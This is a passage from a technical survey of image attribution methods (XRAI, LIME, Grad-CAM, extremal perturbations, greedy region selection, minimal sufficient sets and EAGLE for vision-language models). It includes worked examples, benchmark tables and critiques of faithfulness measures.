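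*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two ways around this. Conservative propagation (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights and the normalisation as constants for the given image and sends relevance only through the values that the patches pass to one another. This restores conservation but leaves out why the network attended to one patch rather than another. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. In a comparison on 565 photographs with the transformer ViT-B/16, AttnLRP performed best of all methods on the early part of the deletion curve.

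*Playing the Network Backward* puts the older rules into a common framework. Two players move from the output back toward the pixels, one unit at a time, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A region's attribution is the amount of play that reaches it on the first player's turns minus the amount on the opponent's. If the players decide at each rectifier whether to stop or go on, and both play optimally, the result is the gradient. If they choose among the inputs at random, in proportion to the contributions, the result is the αβ-rule. In the three-region picture, play on the positive side reaches region 1 with probability 3/5 and region 2 with probability 2/5, and play on the negative side always reaches region 3. Multiplying the positive side by α = 2, the negative side by β = 1, and both by the output of 4 gives the (4.8, 3.2, −4) from above.

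The framework can be used to compare the routes that relevance takes through two networks, as well as the maps. When the experimenters randomised the weights from the output downward, the distribution of routes almost immediately reached the level of a completely random network. The maps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, the αβ-map of the fully randomised network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested. The routes thus contain information about the weights that is lost when they are added up into a single score per pixel, so the objection from the randomisation tests still applies when someone looks only at the map.

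Changing how the players behave also produces new rules. One rule, which makes them concentrate on the strongest routes and avoid those that react strongly to noise, placed 71.1% of the attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 64.4% for the best existing method. However, it was less faithful than AttnLRP by the deletion test, scoring 7.48 against 6.43 on the early part of the curve (lower is better), and its maps were over four times as sensitive to small changes in the image as those of the standard αβ-rule. According to the paper, the network's architecture does not determine which game to play, so the choice among rules remains open even when all of them fit into one theory.

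## Ranking the segments of a photograph: XRAI and LIME

Backward rules score each pixel, whereas XRAI and LIME score segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. XRAI sums the integrated gradients within each segment, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the photograph. LIME hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

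### Two pixels that matter equally

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) use a two-pixel image in *XRAI* to argue for attributing outputs to regions. The output is 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127, on a scale from 0 to 255. At every other point on a 20 by 20 grid of brightness values, the output is random between 0 and 0.5, with smooth interpolation between grid points. Moving either pixel away from 127 makes the output drop sharply, so both matter equally at the peak.

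The gradient is zero at the peak, so the plain gradient and gradient times input assign zero to both pixels. Integrated gradients must add up to the full difference in output from the baseline, but for some of these random functions they still assign zero to one of the pixels.

For example, suppose the output is 0.2 for a black image, stays at 0.2 along most of the path, and then climbs to 1. The climb adds 0.4 to each pixel's score. On the flat stretch, the output may rise with pixel 2 and fall just as fast with pixel 1, so that brightening both together changes nothing. Pixel 2 might gain another 0.4 there while pixel 1 loses 0.4, leaving pixel 1 with a final score of 0 and pixel 2 with 0.8. Pixel 1 scores zero because of how the function behaves for dark images, which has no bearing on how it behaves near the peak.

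The sum is 0.8 however the two pixels divide it, but completeness guarantees this only because they make up the entire image. In a photograph, summing the scores in a segment cancels gains and losses between its own pixels, but not those between the segment and the rest of the picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which both animals contain pixels with positive and negative scores for "cat". The scores add up to a positive number in a box around the cat and a negative number in a box around the dog. This is the hoped-for result, though one photograph can't show how often it happens.

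### How XRAI builds its ranking

XRAI has four steps:

1. It segments the photograph six times, using a standard graph-based algorithm with six settings that mainly control segment size, and ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels. The segments overlap, so a dog's eye, its head and its entire body can all be candidates. Kapishnikov and colleagues do this so that the result depends less on any one segmentation.
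2. It widens every segment by 5 pixels. Segment boundaries usually follow edges in the image, and the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together.
3. It computes integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one. Adding white lets dark pixels score too, such as those of a black beetle. If brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1, the black baseline weights a pixel by $x$ and the white one by $1-x$. The weights add up to 1 for every pixel.
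4. It starts with an empty mask $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest attribution per unit of new area:

$$g_s=\frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $s\setminus M$ contains the pixels of the segment that are not yet in the mask.

The following areas and scores are invented. The segment for the whole dog contains the segment for its face.

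| Segment | Area in pixels | Total attribution | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 100 | 50 | **0.50** | added | added |
| Whole dog | 400 | 110 | 0.275 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| Ball | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | **0.25** | added |
| Grass | 600 | −6 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The face ranks first, although the whole dog has more than twice its total attribution. Once the face is in the mask, the dog would add 300 new pixels with a total attribution of 60, so its gain falls to 0.20 per pixel and the ball ranks second. The rest of the dog ranks third and the grass last. A user can then display the top-ranked part of the image, such as the top 5% or 20% of its area.

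The results in the XRAI paper come from a variant that averages attribution over the mask and the new segment together. In round 2, the ball would score 60/140, or 0.43. A segment that added only 5 pixels with no attribution would score 50/105, or 0.48, and rank above the ball. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that averaging over the new pixels alone can give better results.

### Grad-CAM and the information curves

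The strongest competitor in their tests was Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016. Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ in that layer, it averages the gradient of the class score $y$ over all positions, and uses the average as the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{uv}\Big),$$

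where $Z$ is the number of positions. It then enlarges $L$ to the size of the photograph. In ResNet-50 with the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer is a 7 by 7 grid, so each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth regions of a Grad-CAM map therefore come from the network's grid, whereas XRAI's regions follow edges in the photograph.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compare methods by sharpening a blurred copy of the image step by step, as in the insertion test. At each stage they record the classifier's performance and estimate the image's information content from its compressed file size relative to the original's. The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images classified correctly against this estimate. The softmax information curve (SIC) instead plots the probability of the original class, relative to its probability for the sharp image. A larger area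 under either curve is better.

| Method | ResNet50-V2, SIC | ResNet50-V2, AIC | Inception, SIC | Inception, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
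| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM perform much better than the pixel methods and similarly to each other. Grad-CAM leads on one of the four measures and trails by 0.001 on another. XRAI's lead is clearer on agreement with object outlines, where its area under the curve is 0.836 and Grad-CAM's is 0.742. But agreement with outlines, like agreement with boxes, is weak evidence of faithfulness.

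The curves also favour connected regions by design. Scattered sharp pixels compress badly, so a grainy map produces a larger file than a connected one with the same number of pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over area because they thought measuring area penalised coherent regions, which people find easier to read. The aim is reasonable, but it mixes readability with faithfulness. On ResNet50-V2, an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all scores higher on AIC than both the gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline.

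### LIME: hiding segments and fitting a line

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default version. It splits the photograph once into $d$ segments, often around 100, using an algorithm called Quickshift. It makes 1,000 copies and hides each segment in each copy with probability 1/2, filling hidden segments with their own average colour. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs $y_i$:

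$$\min_\beta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_jz_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies with more visible segments, and $\lambda$ sets a small penalty on large coefficients. The user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

With equal weights and a very large number of copies, each coefficient approaches a simple quantity, the average output when the segment is visible minus the average output when it is hidden:

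$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=0].$$

The three-region picture (3, 1, 1), with the output max(0, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃) and black as the fill, has only eight such copies. The output averages 3.5 over the four in which region 1 is visible and 0.75 over the other four, so region 1 gets a coefficient of 2.75. Regions 2 and 3 get 1.75 and −0.75. These coefficients are close to the Shapley values of about 2.83, 1.83 and −0.67, but they add up to 3.75 rather than 4. The fitted line has an intercept of 0.25 and predicts −0.5 when only region 3 is visible, which the rectifier makes impossible. The coefficients also don't show that region 3 lowers the output only when another region is visible.

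Interactions can also make the scores depend heavily on segment size. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If one segment contains the whole shape, its coefficient is about 1. If the shape is spread over $p$ segments, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, because hiding any one of the others makes the detector output 0. Four segments get 1/8 each, for a total of 1/2, while eight get 1/128 each, for a total of 1/16. Finer segments therefore make the shape look less important, even though the detector and the image are the same. Most classifiers tolerate some missing pixels, so the effect should usually be milder.

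For models that respond smoothly to their inputs, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients resemble the sums of integrated gradients over the same segments. XRAI also starts from such sums but divides each sum by the segment's area, so a large segment with weak evidence throughout can rank high in LIME and low in XRAI.

LIME's random copies also rarely resemble the original photograph. With 100 segments, about 96% of them show between 40 and 60 segments, so the weights $\pi_i$ have almost no nearby copies to emphasise. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that as the number of segments grows, the classifier's outputs also vary less and the explanations become more confused. More copies reduce the random error, but the number needed may be large. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a number growing with the seventh power of $d$ is enough, although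 this is a worst-case guarantee and typical photographs may need far fewer.

The default fill can also hide a segment's importance. Replacing an evenly coloured segment with its own average colour barely changes the image, so the segment's coefficient is near zero even if the network relies on it.

### Independent comparisons

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise melanoma and compared the maps from seven methods with the lesion outlines in 500 skin images. Aksoy measured intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the lesion divided by the total area they cover. This measure requires a threshold for the map, so Aksoy took the area under the curve for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, where a perfect score is 0.9. XRAI scored highest at 0.184, followed by LIME at 0.141. Grad-CAM scored 0.115 and integrated gradients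 with a black baseline scored 0.061.

XRAI led for lesions of every size, but on small ones it scored only 0.106, against 0.096 for a blur-based version of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, as expected from its coarse grid. The ranking also depended on the threshold, with LIME slightly ahead of XRAI at 0.7 (0.157 to 0.148). Grad-CAM may have been at a disadvantage because Aksoy applied it to an earlier group of layers that had not been retrained on skin images. The scores measure only how well each method locates lesions.

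*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024) used the information curves, and XRAI often did not score highest. On brain scans, XRAI had an AIC area of 0.033, compared with 0.084 for ScoreCAM. ScoreCAM is related to Grad-CAM but weights the feature maps by the model's confidence instead of gradients. By SIC, a random mask scored highest on the brain scans with 0.705, followed by ScoreCAM (0.579) and XRAI (0.574). On chest X-rays, a refined version of integrated gradients had the highest SIC area at 0.735, while the random mask scored 0.683 and XRAI 0.610. XRAI had the highest AIC area on the X-rays, but it was only 0.055.

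We can't learn much about the other methods from a measure on which a random mask wins. The random mask probably wins partly because Brima and Atemkeng replaced compressed file size with the entropy of the image's brightness histogram. Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged, so scattered pixels are no longer penalised relative to a compact patch. This removes much of the advantage that the original curves give to connected regions.

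### How much comes from the segments and how much from the scores

XRAI uses the same pixel scores as black-and-white integrated gradients but groups them into segments. In XRAI's own results, this grouping raised the SIC area from 0.575 to 0.749 on ResNet50-V2 and from 0.601 to 0.720 on Inception. Some of this gain occurs because the measure favours connected regions.

In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) did the reverse, keeping XRAI's segmentation and ranking but replacing the pixel scores. Their network detected whether a lung scan used a contrast agent. They compared the maps with expert outlines on 290 slices, using the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). At the best threshold, averaged noisy gradients reached 0.58, black-and-white integrated gradients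 0.51, integrated gradients from black 0.36 and random scores 0.09. Agreement with the experts therefore depended heavily on the pixel scores, even with the same segmentation method.

A good overlap also does not show that the scores are faithful. When Brocki and colleagues masked pixels in the order of their signed scores, both versions of integrated gradients did no better than random at separating important pixels from unimportant ones. Ranking by absolute values improved both versions greatly and raised their Dice coefficients to 0.64 and 0.63. Brocki and colleagues add that averaging within a segment loses information when scores cancel out. The same cancellation makes the sum reliable in the two-pixel example. It can remove either an artefact or real evidence, depending on the network.

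In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested methods that hide segments, using over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They hid pixels from least to most important, then in the opposite order, and used the difference in the remaining class probability as the score, so higher is better. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with segments that follow colour raised LIME's average score from 15.0% to 17.4%, and blending the scores across segment borders raised it to 18.2%. With the same segments and blending, RISE's formula, which averages the output over random masks, scored 18.8%, and a version of the Shapley value scored 18.3%.

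When the copies are sampled randomly, the choice of formula has little effect only if there are many more copies than segments. With 50 random copies, LIME scored 6.8% and RISE 16.0%. A linear model of 49 segments has 50 unknowns, so 50 copies leave no spare data to average out errors. With 4,000 or 8,000 copies, the scores were 25.8% and 25.6%. When the copies followed a fixed pattern, such as hiding one segment at a time, all the formulas scored the same even with about 50 copies.

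The best choice of segments depends on the images. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas people had marked on biological images. The difference is larger for scanned documents, which have no natural objects for a colour-based algorithm to find. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages and ran LIME with several segmentations on invoices, budgets and forms. The "text boxes" below come from text-recognition software, and SLIC is another algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position.

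| Segmentation | Agreement between repeated runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

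With SLIC, the linear model explains only about a fifth of the variation in the classifier's output, so its coefficients miss most of how the classifier responds when segments are removed. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good ranking, as adding a single region for the background gave the best fit in the study and the worst deletion score. Repeatable results aren't necessarily faithful either, since a plain grid was more repeatable than the text boxes but scored worse on both insertion and deletion.

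The choice of segments also determined whether LIME exposed a known flaw in the data. Many of the pages carry identification codes that reveal their class, and classifiers learn to use these codes instead of the rest of the page. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found 15 in which LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. LIME with SLIC placed the code among its top five segments in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. This comparison favours the text boxes because the 15 documents were chosen by the text-box result, which leaves out any page where only SLIC found the code. Telnoff and colleagues attribute SLIC's poor results to its merging the small code with the background. In one of their examples, SLIC also split the code across several segments, which by Garreau and Mardaoui's calculation can reduce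 the code's scores just as severely as merging.

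## Finding the smallest set of regions that preserves a decision

LIME and XRAI give each segment of a photograph its own score. The top few segments make a short explanation, but the classifier may need more than those to reach the same decision, because separate scores don't capture how segments act together. Selection methods search directly for a set of segments that preserves the decision. They can test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, since a photograph cut into 49 segments has 2⁴⁹ of them, or about 563 trillion.

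### Optimising a mask of fixed size

The extremal perturbations method of Fong and colleagues searches for the best mask of each given area, without using predefined regions. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi used one formula that rewarded a high class score and penalised large or ragged masks. Its result depended on the weight of each penalty, and there was no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. Fixing the area removes the need to balance the size of the mask against the class score.

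The search uses gradients, so mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 while it runs. To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the values and heavily penalize their squared difference from a target list. For a mask of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The penalty fixes the number of ones and pushes every value toward 0 or 1. They allow only smooth masks, because an unrestricted search usually finds odd patterns that trigger abnormal responses in the network.

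For the VGG16 classifier, the method runs 1,600 optimisation steps for each of six areas between 5% and 80% of the image, then selects the smallest area that scores at least as high as the full image. In the porcupine photograph, keeping 15% of the image was enough to meet this criterion, and blurring a selected 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

By definition, no mask smaller than an extremal one reaches the threshold. But the search follows gradients from one starting point, so it may miss a smaller mask that also reaches the threshold. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, replaced the mask with a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area, and computes the mask value at that pixel. They trained it five times for each image, from different random weights.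 For some photographs, these runs produced plausible masks that did not overlap at all.

### Adding one region at a time

A greedy search adds one region at a time. It first tries each region on its own and keeps the one with the highest value. At each later step, it tries each remaining region together with those already kept and adds the one that gives the highest value. Ranking 49 regions this way takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 evaluations. Because the search never removes a region it has kept, it can miss a better set that starts with a different region.

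For some objectives, mathematicians have put a limit on how bad the result can be. A function $F$ of sets is submodular if it has diminishing returns, which means that a region $r$ adds at least as much to a small set $A$ as to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A\cup\{r\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{r\})-F(B),\qquad A\subseteq B,\ r\notin B.$$

For example, a second wheel may add little to the score for "bus" if one wheel is already visible. If, in addition, adding a region never lowers $F$, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best value possible for a set of its size.

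Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, designed an objective with this guarantee in mind. It is the sum of four scores, with equal weights:

- Consistency is the similarity between the target and the features that the network computes when only the regions in $S$ are visible. For a classifier, the target can be the weights of the chosen class in the last layer.
- Collaboration is one minus the same similarity when the regions in $S$ are black and the rest are visible. It is high if the target needs $S$.
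- Confidence measures how certain the network is about the partly black picture, whichever class it prefers.
- Effectiveness adds up, over the regions in $S$, the distance in feature space from each region to its nearest neighbour in $S$. It rewards variety.

Chen and colleagues' proof that the sum is submodular has two problems. First, it assumes that each region is so small that it hardly changes the first, second and third scores, whatever else is visible, which excludes the interactions that make the search hard. Second, the inequality then depends on effectiveness, which does not always have diminishing returns. For example, two regions whose features point 90° apart are a distance of 1 from each other under the paper's cosine distance, so the score is 2. Adding a region halfway between them lowers the score to 0.88. If the set also contains a region 10° inward from each of the original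 two, adding the same halfway region raises the score by 0.18, so it adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one.

Without the proof, the 63% guarantee no longer applies, and greedy search is a heuristic that has to be judged by its results. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the successor method, LiMA, in a second paper called *Less is More*. They do not claim submodularity for it, and say that regions may reinforce or interfere with one another.

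The 2024 version also depends on an existing saliency map. It cuts a bird photograph into 100 patches, ranks them by the map, and groups them in fours to make 25 regions. The best map came from HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output and was proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence*. On 600 bird photographs, the search improved this map's insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and its deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061 (lower is better). With a plain 7 by 7 grid and no map, the deletion score was 0.106, worse than for the HSIC map alone. On faces, the effectiveness term, which does not involve the target, had an insertion score of 0.562 by itself, compared with 0.575 for the complete objective. The results therefore seem to depend largely on the map.

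LiMA starts from ordinary superpixels instead. It also weights consistency at 20, collaboration at 5, confidence at 0.05 and effectiveness at 0.01. To save time, it ranks regions from both ends. Each round picks the best remaining region for the front of the ranking and one of the eight worst-scoring candidates for the back. Two regions leave the pool each round, so ranking 49 regions takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225. Scoring a candidate generally takes two model runs, one with the set visible and one with it hidden, so the total can reach 1,660 runs.

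Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on 5,000 correctly classified photographs for each network. These are the results for ResNet-101. The last measure, μFidelity, is the correlation between the scores of parts of the image and the drop in the output when those parts are hidden.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
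| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.383 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.087 | 0.445 | 0.581 |
| 2024 greedy search | 0.064 | 0.506 | not reported |
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.420 |

LiMA has by far the best insertion score, and only integrated gradients have a better deletion score. But its objective is close to what these two tests measure. Consistency rewards a strong response to the visible regions on a black canvas, as insertion does here, and collaboration rewards a weak response after their removal, as deletion does. The results show that the search is good at finding an order of regions that meets these criteria. They are weaker evidence that a region's score describes its effect in other contexts. HSIC-Attribution does clearly better on μFidelity, which is further from the search objective.

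The same search can be run on a misclassified image to find regions that favour the correct class. On 400 misclassified bird photographs, the 2024 version reached an average confidence of 0.451 in the correct species at the best point of its search, compared with 0.249 when regions were revealed in the order of the HSIC map. Chen and colleagues interpret the regions left out at that point as the cause of the error. This goes further than the evidence, because a search that tries many subsets can find one that happens to produce high confidence in the correct species. In their results without a saliency map, the best confidence rose from 0.451 with a 5 by 5 grid to 0.547 with a 12 by 12 grid, which gave the search more subsets to choose from. The LiMA paper describes such a result more cautiously, as counterfactual evidence about the model.

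The selected regions can also change when the picture is flipped or rotated. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use the order in which LiMA selects regions as a training signal, so that a network learns to rely on corresponding regions in the original and the transformed picture. For the transformer ViT-B/16, this raised a measure of the attributions' stability from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. The stability may have started low partly because some photographs have several sufficient sets, and a flip changes which one the search finds first.

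### Minimal sets, and why an image can have several

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, begin with a definition instead of an objective. For them, an explanation is a set of pixels that satisfies two conditions:

1. The classifier still chooses its original class when a masking value replaces every pixel outside the set.
2. No smaller set contained in this one satisfies the first condition.

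The second condition makes the set minimal but not necessarily the smallest, since another minimal set in the image may have fewer pixels. The first condition requires only that the top class stay the same, so the classifier's confidence in that class may fall a long way.

For the three-region picture (3, 1, 1) with output max(0, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃), we can replace "keeps the class" with "keeps the output at 2 or more". Regions 1 and 2 each meet this condition alone, so each is a minimal set.

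Finding minimal sets exactly is intractable for real images, so Chockler and colleagues wrote a program, ReX, that approximates them. ReX divides the image into four random rectangles and tests every combination of them. It then subdivides the rectangles that matter until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. If the class depends on two rectangles together, ReX leaves one intact while it subdivides the other. It repeats the process with new random divisions, averages the resulting pixel scores, and adds pixels from the highest score down until the classifier outputs the original class again. The final set is therefore sufficient, though it may not be minimal. It averages 3% to 5% of the image, and for one photograph of a ladybird it was less than 1%.

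In one of their examples, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The rear tyre alone is enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as a bus. So is the front tyre together with a very small piece of the rear one. After ten random divisions, the map has a peak on either side of the person, but after 100 the rear tyre dominates. Averaging over more divisions makes the ranking more stable but obscures the second explanation.

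Other programs deliberately search for several explanations. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, report that many images have more than one explanation, and that their tool MultEX finds more of them than earlier methods on three models and three datasets. Byra and Skibbe generate further masks by penalising overlap with earlier ones. Some of the later masks cover backgrounds or textures that usually accompany the object, which could reveal a shortcut that a single mask on the object would hide.

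A list of minimal sufficient sets is unlikely to be complete. Suppose a classifier recognises an object whenever any five of its ten parts are visible. There are 252 ways to choose five parts, and each is a minimal sufficient set. A search that forbids overlap can find at most two, because two sets use up all ten parts. Both would be correct explanations, but a user could easily mistake them for the only ones.

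*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set share at least one region if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that it never loses the original class when more of the image becomes visible. If the sets had no region in common, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible, and the classifier would still give the original class. The rule fails for the three-region picture at a threshold of 3. Region 1 is sufficient because it gives 3 alone, and region 2 is necessary because removing it from the full picture leaves 3 − 1 = 2. These two sets do not overlap because region 2 is needed only to offset region 3, which lowers the output.

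### Either region, or both

Suppose two networks each output 0 or 1 for a picture with two regions. Either region alone is enough to preserve the first network's output, but both are needed to preserve the second's.

| | Either region suffices | Both regions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither region | 0 | 0 |
| Output with region 1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with region 2 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both regions | 1 | 1 |
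| Occlusion scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

Removing either region alone from the first network's picture doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both regions a score of zero, as if neither mattered. In the second network, removing either region eliminates the output.

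Each region has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both networks. In the first network, whichever region is added first raises the output to 1, and in the second, whichever is added last does. Each region is added first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so it contributes 1/2 on average. LIME's coefficients also approach 1/2 if all copies have equal weight. Any other complete method that treats interchangeable regions equally gives the same scores, because the two scores must be equal and add up to 1. A user therefore can't tell from these scores whether covering one region will leave the output unchanged or reduce it to 0.

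A separate score for the pair would distinguish the networks. Removing both regions lowers the output by 1 in both networks, which is 1 more than the sum of the drops from separate removals in the first network and 1 less in the second. The minimal sets also distinguish them, even if a program returns only one set, because that set contains one region for the first network and two for the second.

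An earlier version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) defines a cause in a way that covers the first network. A pixel is a cause if there is some other set of pixels, called the witness, such that masking any part of the witness leaves the class unchanged but masking the witness and the pixel together changes it. If we apply this definition to regions, regions 1 and 2 are each other's witnesses, so both are causes even though removing either one alone has no effect. In the second network, the witness is empty.

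The 2026 version also gives each pixel a degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. Applied to regions instead of pixels, this gives 1 to each region in the first network and 1/2 to each in the second. However, the paper's procedure for computing responsibility uses $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of regions one has to mask before the region in question becomes decisive. That gives 1/2 in the first network and 1 in the second. The two formulas rank the networks in opposite orders, so a reader of a responsibility map has to know which formula produced it.

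Greedy search has trouble with the second network. Suppose the two regions are mixed with 47 irrelevant ones, and the search scores a set of regions only by the network's output for that set. In the first round, all 49 regions have a gain of zero, so the search cannot distinguish the two that matter. If it breaks ties at random, it selects the first of them in about round 17 on average and the other one round later, ending with about 18 regions instead of 2. The objective is not submodular, because the gain from region 2 rises from 0 to 1 once region 1 is in the set. Testing all 1,176 pairs would find the two regions, but testing all groups of three would take 18,424 tests.

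Adding a collaboration score solves this particular problem, since hiding either of the two regions destroys the output and hiding any other region does nothing. But if the two scores have equal weight, the objective becomes

$$F(S)=f(S)+1-f(V\setminus S),$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions. With one of the two important regions selected, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if either suffices, and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 if the network needs both. With both selected it is 2 in each case. The sum guides the search to the right regions and loses the difference between the networks. LiMA's unequal weights preserve the difference during the search, but LiMA uses the unweighted sum when it turns the ranking into a map.

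Even this objective gives no basis for choosing the first region if either of two pairs is enough to preserve the decision, such as regions 1 and 2 or regions 3 and 4. Showing one region alone does not produce the decision, and hiding one leaves the other pair intact. Real networks respond more gradually than the ones in these examples, so exact ties should be rare, but the first choice may still depend on very small differences between regions.

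### Tracing a generated word to the image

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the picture, the prompt and the tokens already written. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, apply region selection to such models with a method called EAGLE. The user picks some tokens $T$ from the answer, such as "cat" in a caption, and the search maximises

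$$F(S)=\sum_{t\in T}\Big[p(y_t\mid S,\text{prompt},y_{<t})+1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S,\text{prompt},y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $p(y_t\mid S,\ldots)$ is the probability the model assigns to the token it originally generated, $y_t$, when it is given only the regions in $S$, with the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ unchanged. The first term rewards sufficient regions and the second rewards necessary ones. A greedy search ranks all the regions.

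Some words hardly depend on the picture. After "a cat is perched", the word "on" is likely whatever the image contains. The obvious check is to compare a word's probability with and without the image, but Chen and colleagues point out that the probability often rises and then falls as regions appear. It might be 0.3 without the image, 0.9 with half of it and 0.3 with all of it, and the comparison would then show no effect. EAGLE instead follows the probability along the entire ranking. If $p_r$ is the probability with the first $r$ regions visible, the influence of the image on the word is

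$$I=\sum_{r}\big(p_r-\min_j p_j\big).$$

In an invented example, the probability of "cat" is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 with one, two and three regions visible, and the probability of "on" is 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95. The influence is 0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for "cat" and 0.01 for "on". A word whose probability never changes has an influence of zero.

The earlier words act like a region that is always visible. If a caption has mentioned a banana tree, "bananas" may be likely with or without the picture, even if the picture alone would also have been enough. This is the either-or case with text in place of one region. A low influence score means that the image adds little to the earlier words, and does not show that the model ignored the image. The image may also have led the model to write "banana tree", and the score for "bananas" leaves out this indirect effect.

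Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods on three families of models. The table below shows the results for captions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with separate columns for words sensitive to the image.

| Method | Insertion, all words | Deletion, all words | Insertion, sensitive words | Deletion, sensitive words | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 0.447 | 0.421 | 22 s |
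| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 63 s |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 0.634 | 0.299 | 436 s |

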